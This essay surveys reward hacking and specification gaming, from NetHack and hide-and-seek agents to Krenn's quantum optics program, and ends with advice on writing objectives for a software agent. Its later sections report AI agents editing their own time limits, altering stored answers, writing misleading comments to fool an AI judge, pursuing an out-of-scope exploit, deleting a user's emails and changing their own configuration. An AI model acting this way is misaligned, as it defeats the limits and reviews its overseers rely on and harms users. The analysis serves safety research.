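*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that ranked agents by number of wins and then by median score. No agent came close to winning, so the median score decided the order. Some agents stayed on the top levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. This probably helps explain why so many of them starved, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. The top-ranked agent had a median score of 5,300. A player needs at least 12,200 points to win, and people who win score 6.98 million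 on average.

At least some of this camping was probably a choice by the human competitors, although Dharna and colleagues present it as something the agents learned. The top three entries followed rules that people had written by hand, and Hambro's team calls the restriction to the upper levels intentional.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, set a NetHack agent the task of finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. A language model compared pairs of in-game messages, such as "The door opens", and the researchers turned its preferences into an extra reward for apparent progress. The agent also earned a reward of 50 when the program running the task detected the Oracle next to it. Instead of going down to look for the Oracle, the agent learned to do the following:

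1. It survived for thousands of turns, almost always on the first level, until it met a yellow mould.
2. It killed the mould and ate it, which made its character hallucinate.
3. It stood near another monster without attacking. A hallucinating character sees monsters as other creatures, and their appearance keeps changing.
4. When the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program recorded a success.

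Klissarov's team reports a success rate of about 30 per cent, while Dharna's team reports 40 per cent. Earlier methods had made no meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the task reward alone didn't find the trick either.

The Minecraft agent first learned to imitate people in online videos, and OpenAI researchers then rewarded it for obtaining items. If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills, the item appears in the inventory, although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward function counted these items anyway, so the agent got the reward for a crafting table it couldn't use to make a wooden pickaxe. The researchers think this is the main reason it never learned to make the pickaxe.

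### Surprises that researchers valued

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with boxes, ramps and walls. After a head start, the hiders earned 1 point at each step if they were all out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse. Neither team earned points for using the objects, but both learned to use them.

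| Games played, approximately | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders lock the ramps at the edge of the area |
| 380 million | Seekers climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps. But seekers can still ride on top of a box, which the researchers call surfing. The simulation lets agents push themselves along even when they are off the ground, so a seeker that grips the box it is standing on moves the box too. The researchers count surfing among six strategies that show what agents can learn through competition, but in their discussion they also list it among "unwanted behaviors".

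The researchers whose simulated humanoid moved on its hips were collecting different ways of moving, and had dropped the rule about falls to see what else would turn up. In an earlier experiment, a six-legged robot similarly turned upside down and moved without using its feet.

The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design quantum optics experiments that would produce entanglement, a link between particles that makes measurements of them correlated. The program combined simulated lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory equipment at random and calculated what each arrangement would do to the light. It also saved useful arrangements to build on later.

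In March 2014, Krenn let the program use two crystals that could each produce a pair of linked photons (particles of light). Each pair could be linked in three ways, which Krenn compares to both photons being red, both green or both blue. Two pairs would give at most 3 × 3 = 9 combinations. A week later, Krenn found that the program had designed an experiment with a 10-dimensional entangled state.

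Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, all four photons came from either the first crystal or the second, and quantum mechanics allowed both possibilities at once. This made the photons' origin another property that could be entangled. Krenn and his doctoral supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days to work this out. They realised the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that nobody had connected with entanglement.

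### What the designer intended

An exploit the designer did not intend is not necessarily a failure. Krenn had not intended a 10-dimensional state, and AlphaGo's designers had not planned Move 37. A rule that counted every unintended exploit as a failure would include both, along with the circling boat.

The distinction between a discovery and a failure works better if "intended" refers to the designer's broader purpose. Krenn wanted complex forms of entanglement and got one. The researchers who trained the boat wanted it to race, and circling in a lagoon does not help it do so.

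Designers may have more than one purpose, though. Baker's team wanted to know whether competition could keep producing new strategies, and surfing is good evidence that it can. But they also wanted skills relevant to people, and people can't move a box by standing on it and pulling. Moving on the hips likewise suits a search for varied gaits but not an attempt to teach a robot to walk.

Different people may also want different things from the same game. *BotHack*, which *LuckyMera* (2023) describes as the first hand-written program to win NetHack, relied mostly on an exploit. According to *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), it "farmed" monsters called black puddings, creating and killing large numbers of them to gain experience and items. The exploit suited a program built to win, but NetHack's developers later disabled it, so they presumably didn't want players to win that way.

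It can also be hard to tell what the designers intended. Groß and colleagues cite the games scholar James Newman, who used official documentation to judge which techniques in *Ocarina of Time* were intended but conceded the difficulty. Even a full statement from Nintendo wouldn't determine which techniques speedrunners use. They know that Nintendo did not intend the Infinite Sword Glitch, and they use it anyway.

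### What the participants permit

Speedrunners judge an exploit by the rules they have agreed on for each category of run, rather than by what the game's designers intended. The Infinite Sword Glitch is legal in an any% run and illegal in a glitchless one, although Nintendo's intentions are the same in both.

It explains less about AI agents, because most of what they did broke no rules. *CoastRunners* has no rule against circling, and if players created a category for the highest score, the agent's run would be a strong entry. The NetHack competitors who kept their agents on the upper levels also played within the rules, but their agents were still a long way from winning the game, which was the challenge the organisers had set.

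The agents in the hide-and-seek experiment had no way to agree on rules. Only the researchers could permit or forbid surfing, and only after seeing it. To decide, they would have to consider what the experiment was for, so permission depends on the designer's purpose.

Approving some results doesn't make them valid. Minecraft players could vote to accept phantom crafting tables, but the vote wouldn't let them build a pickaxe with one. Krenn's colleagues couldn't make the 10-dimensional state valid by approving it, because its validity depends on how light behaves.

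People can also withdraw permission for an exploit when they learn what harm it can do. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller for a tokamak, a fusion reactor that uses magnets to confine plasma, an electrically charged gas. The controller kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils that engineers had installed for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the researchers not to use it again. The controller had broken no rule, since it had been free to use those coils until then, and the physicists objected because the strategy was dangerous.

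### Whether the result is useful elsewhere

Krenn's result was useful well beyond the program that found it. Krenn and colleagues worked out how to apply the idea by hand to many other experiments. They also noticed that the number of ways to combine one, two, three and four sources of photon pairs was 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, which matched a known sequence in graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Physicists can now translate questions about these experiments into questions about networks, and several laboratories have observed effects predicted this way.

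Neither a phantom crafting table nor a hallucinated Oracle has any such use. Another agent in Dharna's collection learned to play the shooting game *Doom* inside a neural network's imitation of it, and moved in ways that stopped the monsters there from firing. A trick like that fails in the real game, which doesn't have the network's errors.

But usefulness does not explain the praise for speedrunners. The Infinite Sword Glitch has no use outside *Ocarina of Time*, yet players value what it lets them do. If their enjoyment counts as a use, almost any exploit is useful to somebody. For example, the circling boat has become a standard warning about badly chosen rewards, and the hallucinating agent exposed a fault in the Oracle task. Krakovna and colleagues point out that researchers who want only to improve learning algorithms can regard a loophole as "a good sign", because the algorithm has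 found a new way to achieve its objective.

An exploit's usefulness may also be impossible to judge at first. Krenn's team spent months investigating the link with graph theory. A robot with damaged feet might benefit from moving on its hips, but somebody would have to build and test one to find out.

Baker's team tested whether hide-and-seek had taught their agents anything useful for other tasks by comparing them with untrained agents and with agents that had learned by seeking novelty. On three of five new tasks, such as placing boxes on marked sites, the hide-and-seek agents learned faster and ended up performing better. This is modest evidence that the training as a whole taught them something useful, but it doesn't show that surfing contributed.

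The table applies the three criteria to each case.

| Case | Designer's broader purpose | Permission | Use outside the score | How people treated it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling boat | Not served | No rule against it | As a warning | Failure |
| NetHack camping | Not served | Within the competition's rules | None shown | Good ranking, poor play |
| Hallucinated Oracle | Not served | No rule against it | Exposed a fault | Failure |
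| Phantom crafting | Not served | No rule against it | Exposed a fault | Failure |
| Box surfing | Served in part | Decided afterwards | None shown | Both |
| Moving on the hips | Served | Fall rule removed | Untested | Welcome surprise |
| Speedrun glitches | Not served | Depends on the category | Enjoyment | Achievement or foul |
| 10-dimensional state | Served | Equipment allowed | New physics | Discovery |

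Judging an exploit by the designer's purpose gives the right answer most often. It fails for speedrunning because the players have replaced Nintendo's purpose with their own. The criteria therefore work better together. People first have to decide whose purpose counts, and permission matters to that decision. They can then ask whether the exploit serves that purpose and what else it does. The tokamak physicists came to admire a strategy and reject it by asking these questions.

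### One score, two verdicts

The score contains none of this information. The boat's total would be the same whether people treated the run as a failed race or as a record in a high-score category. The Oracle task gave the same reward of 50 for a hallucinated Oracle as for the real one. The seekers earned the same reward for spotting a hider while surfing on a box as they did from the ground.

The number 10 did not settle Krenn's case either, because a bug in the simulation could have produced it. Krenn became confident in the result after working out how the photons behaved and recognising the earlier technique. In the Oracle case, the agent's success rate looked excellent, and the researchers discovered the problem by examining what the agent was doing.

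A player can even score higher while playing worse. Some expert NetHack players try to win with as few points as possible. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains NetHack agents on the score, but for this reason also reports a separate measure of progress.

The score also rewards conduct that most players would dislike, such as killing the pet that a NetHack character starts with. Klissarov and colleagues found that an agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99.4 per cent of games. An agent trained only on the language model's preferences did so in 33.4 per cent and still scored higher. Someone comparing only the scores would have picked the better agent but missed this difference in behaviour.

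A better score could separate exploits from discoveries, but only after somebody had decided which was which. A reward that excludes hallucinated Oracles, for example, works because its designer has already judged them to be failures. The designer can't derive that judgement from the old score.

### What happened after the patches

Some people think these exploits come from ordinary mistakes in specifying a task, and that the designer should find and patch each one. Krakovna's team also attributes such behaviour to the task description rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm. Booth, Knox and colleagues report that experts usually use trial and error to design rewards that give frequent feedback.

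Several patches worked as intended. The tokamak researchers removed the controller's access to the misused coils and retrained it, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain. Klissarov's team changed the Oracle task so that success counted only when the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still solved the task, though less often. Raising the novelty threshold got the flower-watching agent to explore.

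The hide-and-seek patches had a different result. At first the play area had no boundary, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty of 10 for going too far outside. The seekers later learned to surf, and the hiders learned to push ramps out through the new walls by hitting a corner at the right angle.

Something similar happened in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, where researchers gave agents extra rewards for damaging enemy units. Some units had shields that recovered over time, so the agents let the shields recover and damaged them again instead of finishing the units off. In experiments without these extra rewards, the agents left the area in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers had to change the boundary as well.

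These stories are a poor basis for estimating how often patches fail, because Dharna and colleagues collected them for being surprising. A fairer estimate would require following every patch in a large set of training environments and counting how many led to another exploit. The stories do show that removing one exploit doesn't mean an environment has no others.

A mathematical result explains why it is hard to rule them all out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls two reward functions unhackable if raising the average reward from one can never lower the average from the other. This is a demanding condition, even for a score that puts every outcome in the right order. Suppose a designer values a boat's results as follows:

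| Result | Value to the designer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Gets halfway | 1 | 5 |
| Finishes | 10 | 10 |

A risky boat that finishes 40 per cent of the time and otherwise sinks at the start has an average value of 4 and an average score of 4. A safe boat that always gets halfway has a value of 1 and a score of 5. Training that turns the risky boat into the safe one raises the average score but lowers the average value, even though the score correctly ranks finishing above getting halfway, and getting halfway above sinking.

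If an agent can choose among its behaviours with any probabilities, a proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward is unhackable only if one of the two is constant. But this doesn't show that the damage will be large. In this example, the agent still gets the highest possible score by finishing every time, so the mismatch matters only if training doesn't reach that score. Unhackable proxies also exist when an agent has only a finite set of behaviours to choose from.

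A fault in a task may go unnoticed for a long time. The Oracle task had accepted hallucinations before Klissarov's agent attempted it, but earlier agents had never exploited this. When the researchers reworded the language model's prompt without changing its meaning, the new agent went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. If they had tried only that wording, they could have concluded that the task was sound.

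Greater skill can make an exploit more or less likely. Krakovna's team warns that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, as happened with the Oracle. In Minecraft, however, an agent that had imitated only the opening minutes of human play did not fall for phantom crafting. It was better at making real tools, which led to larger rewards than the phantom ones.

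People who call for patching every exploit also assume that somebody has already recognised each one as a mistake. Baker's team did not remove surfing from the simulation, and the hiders responded with a sixth strategy that nobody had predicted. Krenn could easily have told the program to discard any result above nine dimensions as an error, since nine seemed to be the limit. The patch would have worked as intended, but Krenn would have missed the discovery.

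## How to specify objectives for autonomous AI agents

Krenn's program only simulated experiments, so Krenn could decide what the 10-dimensional state was worth after the program finished. An agent that works for hours on a real project may delete files or publish its work before anyone checks it, so its designer has to decide more in advance.

Suppose the maintainers of a software library, the people responsible for its code, give an agent ten hours and the instruction "improve this library". A library is ready-made code that other programs use, and this invented one reads dates from spreadsheets. It could become faster, more accurate or easier to use. People who hold the three views of objectives would set the agent up differently:

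| Decision | Drop the objective | Keep the objective | Leave it to human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | A copy of the library and freedom to explore | A clear goal, such as halving the run time | Examples of changes the maintainers liked, and a way to ask questions |
| What it does with an unexpected idea | Follows it if it seems interesting | Follows it if it may serve the goal | Asks, if the maintainers might care |
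| When it stops | When the time runs out | When it reaches the goal | When the maintainers are satisfied |
| How people pick the result | By choosing afterwards | By the measure they set | By judging throughout |

The advice conflicts most when the agent finds something unexpected. After three hours of work on speed, it might notice that the library could also detect mistyped dates. Stanley and Lehman's argument favours following the idea, because it may be a stepping stone to something better. A defender of objectives would have the agent note the idea and go back to improving speed. Someone who trusts human judgement would have it ask the maintainers, but they may be asleep, and an agent that waits for every answer will get little done in ten hours.

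All of this advice is about results. It doesn't cover what the agent may do to achieve them, such as whether it can publish a new version on its own.

### Control and creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can keep the products of an open-ended search safe without ending its creativity. They distinguish three things:

- The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes for, including that nobody comes to harm.
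- The explicit incentives are what the program actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if they can learn for themselves.

Designers of an ordinary search usually translate the ideal objective directly into an explicit incentive. In an open-ended search, they often have to guess which incentives will eventually produce something good, so their job is more like regulating an economy than designing a product.

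Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, supposing that its ideal objective was beneficial intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce. Humans developed their own incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, which once served reproduction but no longer always do. Ecoffet and colleagues consider this divergence fortunate, because people who cared only about reproduction would have no time for justice or deep intellectual work. Much AI safety research, by contrast, tries to prevent agents from diverging from what their designers specify.

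The example of evolution is less reassuring for a designer. People approve of what evolution produced because they judge it by the values it gave them. Someone who builds AI agents has the role that evolution had, and may not like what the agents come to value instead of the intended goal.

The historical evidence on control is mixed. People bred docile dogs from wolves, and tame foxes in only 30 generations. But people also released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, and the toads failed to reduce the pest and did great ecological damage. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and instead propose experiments. In one, novelty search would look for as many new behaviours as possible without ever testing a robot that crashes into a wall. The number of behaviours lost by avoiding crashes would measure how much that limit reduces creativity.

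### Do open-ended agents need special precautions?

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that open-ended agents pose dangers of their own, which researchers should address before the agents are deployed on a large scale. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, under which a system always goes on to produce something harder to predict. An agent that makes scientific discoveries might therefore produce harmless ones for a long time and then one that helps someone make a dangerous pathogen.

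They write *R*ₜ(*A*) for the harm that an observer expects from a future result *A*, given what the observer has seen by time *t*. The result is acceptably safe if this is no higher than a chosen limit, *ε*. A safety certificate fails if one result meets the limit and a later one, *A*\*, does not:

*R*ₜ(*A*) ≤ *ε* and *R*ₜ(*A*\*) > *ε*

With a limit of 0.05, for example, the expected harm might be 0.01 for tomorrow's work and 0.2 for next month's, so approving tomorrow's work would be no reason to approve next month's. But the observer makes both estimates at time *t*, so a careful operator could stop the agent before next month. The formula leaves out a worse case, in which the estimate for next month is also 0.01 and rises to 0.2 only after the agent has done the work.

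Unpredictable results are not always dangerous. For example, a program could keep composing surprising melodies without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept weaker guarantees for art and games than for robotics or drug discovery. They also suggest that a fixed reward makes an agent easier to predict, which is true only up to a point. The people who trained the racing boat knew its reward and were still surprised by what it did.

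Their examples from practice involve an AI agent called OpenClaw. One copy began deleting a user's emails after the software that condensed its working record dropped an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another copy reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed for two weeks that its behaviour had changed. The email agent was pursuing an assigned task, so giving an agent an objective doesn't protect against this kind of failure.

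Sheth and colleagues also describe a trade-off between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two must make the third worse. This can be true only of a system that already makes the best possible use of its resources. For instance, running a careless project on a better-isolated computer could make it safer without slowing it down. More modestly, they advise research teams to state their chosen balance openly, because a team that doesn't will tend to favour speed and novelty.

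They argue that early analysis can prevent both harm and hasty overregulation, in reply to critics who think safety limits would spoil open-ended systems or delay useful discoveries. Hughes and colleagues link safety more closely to capability. They want researchers to work on both together, because the right precautions may depend on how a system works, and they treat safety as part of the minimum specification for a system worth building. The two positions are compatible if researchers develop precautions alongside the system and finish them before deploying it.

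Dharna and colleagues, who include Lehman and Clune, apply Stanley and Lehman's argument to safety. If developers train an automated monitor to catch reward hacking, the monitor has an objective too, and the agent may learn to game it. Dharna and colleagues doubt that better proxies will keep this from recurring, and they think even a carefully specified objective may prevent the exploration that leads to discoveries. They want systems that can go beyond what we expect while still acting as we intend.

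Stanley and Lehman's argument combines two problems that need different remedies. Dropping an objective may help a search escape a dead end, but it doesn't prevent gaming, as the flower-watching agent showed.

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system and one of the successes that Dharna and colleagues describe, also kept its objective fixed. A language model wrote programs to find the largest set of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three on a line, and an automatic evaluator scored the programs. The researchers noticed that some high-scoring programs treated certain points alike, so they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, without changing the scoring. This led to the largest improvement in the problem's lower bound in 20 years.

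### The specification trap

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a more general case against fixed objectives. Developers may express human values as a reward function, a set of written principles or a model learned from people's choices. Spizzirri gives three arguments that no fixed specification of any of these kinds is enough for a highly capable, autonomous system.

- Facts about what people choose do not establish what anyone ought to choose, a point that goes back to the philosopher David Hume. A person may prefer one answer out of conviction, on a whim or by mistake, and the record of the choice looks the same.
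- Some values have no common measure. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held this view of values such as liberty and equality. If Berlin was right, there are no correct weights for a designer to discover.
- The system changes the world for which people wrote its values. A designer might ask for transparency, meaning clear explanations. A more capable system could then give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer, and the original rule would not distinguish them from honest ones.

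The usual remedies also interfere with one another. Collecting more choices doesn't resolve conflicts between the values those choices express, and keeping several objectives helps little if their meanings change.

Spizzirri is concerned about closed specifications, which stop changing in response to the process they govern, rather than about specifications in general. A closed specification is often adequate for a tool that does a limited task under outside supervision. For more autonomous systems, Spizzirri thinks regular retraining isn't enough, because it only replaces one "dead snapshot" with a newer one. The alternative would be a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, though Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one.

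A specification that is open to revision has dangers too. The OpenClaw agent kept changing its specification by adding to its own instructions. Spizzirri would want such changes to come from contact with human values, but somebody still has to tell good revisions from drift, using a standard that the agent isn't also revising.

### What an incomplete metric does and does not prove

The lack of a complete metric does not by itself show that alignment by specification fails. Suppose there are 1,000 possible changes to the date library, and everyone affected would accept 300 of them. Nobody can list or rank all 300. The maintainers write a cautious specification that permits only 100 changes. A complete specification would permit exactly the 300 acceptable changes, but this one is safe as long as all 100 changes it permits are acceptable, which is a much weaker requirement.

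An incomplete specification can therefore be safe, but this one also rules out 200 acceptable changes, perhaps including the best one. This is the same conflict between control and creativity, and the maintainers can shift the balance by permitting more or fewer changes.

Spizzirri objects that an agent with several conflicting values must still choose one action. It can do so only by applying hidden weights, choosing arbitrarily, or asking someone. But an arbitrary choice does little harm when all the options are acceptable, as when an agent picks one of two good layouts for a manual. The objection is stronger when the agent makes many such choices and the same people lose every time, which a record of who benefits would reveal.

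Großmann (2026) is critical of alignment in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* but reaches a similar conclusion. Großmann argues that human values supply no single, unchanging target, but accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions, and doubts only that alignment can be guaranteed in open-ended use. Mathematicians have shown that no general procedure can check every sufficiently complex program for properties of this kind. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out checking a particular, restricted system.

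Small risks add up over long runs. If each of an agent's actions has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking an important limit, and the agent takes 5,000 actions, the chance that it breaks the limit at least once is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Specification is therefore least reliable when agents run for a long time in environments their designers can't foresee, and an incomplete metric alone is not enough to make it fail.

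Großmann also warns against calling every bad outcome misalignment in hindsight. If in 2000 an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, this might have matched everyone's intentions at the time, even if language models caused harm decades later. Großmann therefore recommends judging an agent against intentions people fixed beforehand.

For exploratory work, this suggests that the maintainers can judge the agent's conduct by limits they set before the run, and wait until after the run to judge the value of what it found. The conduct of the fusion controller that strained its reactor was acceptable by this standard, because it stayed within limits that were themselves at fault.

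### When is misalignment acceptable?

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, start from the assumption that some misalignment will always remain. They write about robots that keep learning after people start using them. Their comparison is with a playground, where designers can't prevent every fall but can limit the height of the equipment and soften the ground. They call the remaining risk acceptable if it meets three conditions:

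- It is limited, which depends on how many people the harm could affect and whether anyone can reverse it, as well as on its likelihood and severity.
- People can publicly justify it, taking account of who bears the risk and who had the power to accept it.
- The assessment can change when new evidence or new conditions appear.

A new version of the date library might save large companies a little time but fail on a few volunteers' old computers. Even if such failures are rare, the maintainers would have to explain why the volunteers should bear them. Measuring average speed wouldn't prompt the maintainers to consider this.

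van Lier and colleagues recommend introducing a robot in four stages. Its developers first test what it can do and make its appearance match its abilities. Experts then decide where it may work. An organisation such as a hospital or museum tries it under supervision and rules out unwanted behaviour, and only then do people use it at home. At each stage they can stop or go back.

The method depends on anticipating how a robot will be unpredictable. A robot's body makes this easier by limiting what it can do. For example, a robot on wheels can't climb a ladder. A software agent with a command line and an internet connection has few such limits, so its operators would have to impose them by restricting the files, accounts and networks it can reach. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work. Their framework also doesn't give a numerical limit for acceptable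 risk, so people can use its conditions to guide their discussion but still disagree about how much risk to allow.

### What AI companies publish

Some developers now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, which are more like written principles than a score. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

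The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. OpenAI also retired much of its detailed guidance on style.

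The document combines fixed limits with learned judgement about what people want. An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) was more specific about one difficulty in long tasks. It instructed the model to work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This is narrower than asking about everything, so the library agent could fix an obvious bug without asking first.

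Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document, used in training, that sets out the company's intentions for Claude and the reasons for them. Reasons may help an agent handle cases that a list does not cover. An agent that knows only "do not delete user files" has no guidance about overwriting them, but one that also knows the rule exists to protect people's work can apply it to both. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always live up to the constitution, so the text alone is not evidence of how the model behaves.

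Examples can also be too easy to teach much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers. A model could get all of those right and still handle a hard case badly. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) offer guidance because they found little that was independent of the companies, and they list eight open problems.

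None of these documents could cover what would improve a particular library, so its maintainers still have to write a specification for the task. The next four sections compare ways to write one for a library that takes 100 milliseconds to read an average file and has 12 known bugs and 8,000 lines of code. All the library's figures are invented.

### One score

The maintainers could tell the agent to reduce the average time the library takes to read 200 sample files. The agent would find the slowest parts of the code, remove repeated work and try faster methods. Many of these changes would be real improvements.

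It could also save time by no longer checking for impossible dates such as 31 February, or by recognising the 200 files and returning stored answers. A researcher on FunSearch told Dharna and colleagues that some programs in that project similarly changed the inputs they were supposed to work on. The system also found where the computer stored the correct answer and altered it to make the task easier.

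Testing on private files that the agent has never seen would reveal stored answers. If the time falls from 100 to 5 milliseconds on the sample files but only to 98 on the private ones, the agent has learned the sample. Skipping the date check would be harder to notice, because it reduces the time on both sets. The maintainers would discover it only if some of the private files contained impossible dates and the maintainers checked the answers as well as the time.

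"Improve this library" is too broad a goal for a single score, which works better for a smaller job, such as speeding up one function whose output a program can check completely.

### Several measures with hard limits

The maintainers could instead record run time, known bugs and length of code, and add limits that no gain can outweigh. Every existing test must pass, every function that other programs use must remain, and memory use may rise by at most 10 per cent. The agent may not edit the tests or use the internet. It might produce these versions:

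| Version | Run time (ms) | Known bugs | Lines of code | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 12 | 8,000 | Yes |
| A | 40 | 12 | 9,500 | Yes |
| B | 90 | 4 | 8,200 | Yes |
| C | 95 | 6 | 8,400 | Yes |
| D | 30 | 3 | 7,000 | No, a function is missing |

The agent can discard C, which is worse than B on every measure, and D, which breaks a limit. It has no basis for choosing between A and B, so it should hand over both and explain the difference.

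The most likely failure is a limit that nobody wrote down. For example, version A might not run on old computers because no test covers them. An agent pushing hard for speed will also tend to use up whatever the limits allow. Signs of this would include a 9.9 per cent increase in memory use and complaints about features that the tests don't cover.

The agent may also bypass a limit that it can edit. Dharna and colleagues describe *The AI Scientist*, a system that carries out machine-learning research automatically. Its developers gave each experiment two hours. When an experiment ran out of time, the system changed the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster.

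An agent can also cross a limit it knows about. Großmann quotes an agent involved in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agent noted that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The maintainers should therefore run the tests on a separate machine and keep the publishing password to themselves. A record of blocked attempts would then show whether the agent had tried to cross a limit.

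### Limits and human review

Reviews can catch limits the maintainers forgot. Under this specification, the agent keeps to the same limits, shows the maintainers its work every two hours, and needs approval before it publishes anything or changes how other programs use the library. When the maintainers see version A, one of them may remember the old computers and add a test for them. They can also choose version B because they care more about bugs, without having to say how many milliseconds a bug is worth.

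Reviewing the agent's work soon becomes the bottleneck. If the agent changes 600 lines an hour and a careful reviewer reads 200, each two-hour block of work takes six hours to review. Sheth and colleagues suggest complexity budgets, which limit how much can change from one step to the next. A budget of 200 lines per review would reduce each review to an hour but also cut the agent's output to a sixth.

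Busy reviewers may rely on the agent's own summary instead of checking its work. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model wrote misleading comments in its code, and an AI judge assessed the comments rather than what the code did. People could make the same mistake. To test for this, the maintainers could ask a colleague to plant ten known faults in the agent's work before each review. If reviewers catch nine at first but only five a month later, while approving changes more quickly, they are probably reviewing less carefully.

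Reviewers may also reject good ideas for being unfamiliar. These mistakes are harder to notice, because nobody gets to use a rejected change and find out that it was good. The maintainers could keep rejected work and later ask someone who doesn't know the original decision to review a sample of it.

### A sandbox with selection afterwards

The most exploratory option is to run ten copies of the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and ask them to make anything interesting with the library. The maintainers then choose what to keep. One agent might add the detector for mistyped dates, another might draw timelines, and a third might find a new way of storing dates that eventually makes everything faster.

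The copies might also fix none of the 12 bugs. Exploration can also take many attempts. FunSearch needed about a million to find a useful new method for packing items into containers, according to Sheth and colleagues. The maintainers would notice a growing number of variations that none of them wants to adopt. They could also give ten other copies the same computing budget and the goal of fixing bugs, then compare how much of each group's work they kept.

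Ecoffet and colleagues propose an experiment for studying predictability that would also help show whether ten copies are worth paying for. The maintainers could let one agent work for two hours, copy it ten times and let the copies continue separately. If all ten end up with much the same library, the extra copies add cost but little variety.

The sandbox also lets the agent look for exploits. The maintainers would want to know that a malformed date crashes the library, as long as the agent crashes only their own copy. In 2026, agents acted on real systems after developers had told them that the exercise was simulated, so whether an exploit is permitted depends on where the exercise ends. The maintainers should enforce that boundary from outside the sandbox and monitor it for attempted connections, because an agent that treats everything as simulated has no reason to report that it has left.

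Anything the maintainers select should meet the same limits and pass the same reviews as ordinary work before they publish it, because choosing a discovery afterwards doesn't make it safe to use. For example, an attractive new way of storing dates may fail on leap years, and people who are excited about it may not think to check.

Maintainers can therefore combine the specifications. For a library that many programs rely on, they could spend eight of the ten hours on known problems, using several measures, enforced limits and reviews before any step that is hard to undo. The other two hours could go to free exploration in the sandbox. They can later give exploration more time if they regularly adopt what it produces, or less if they never do.
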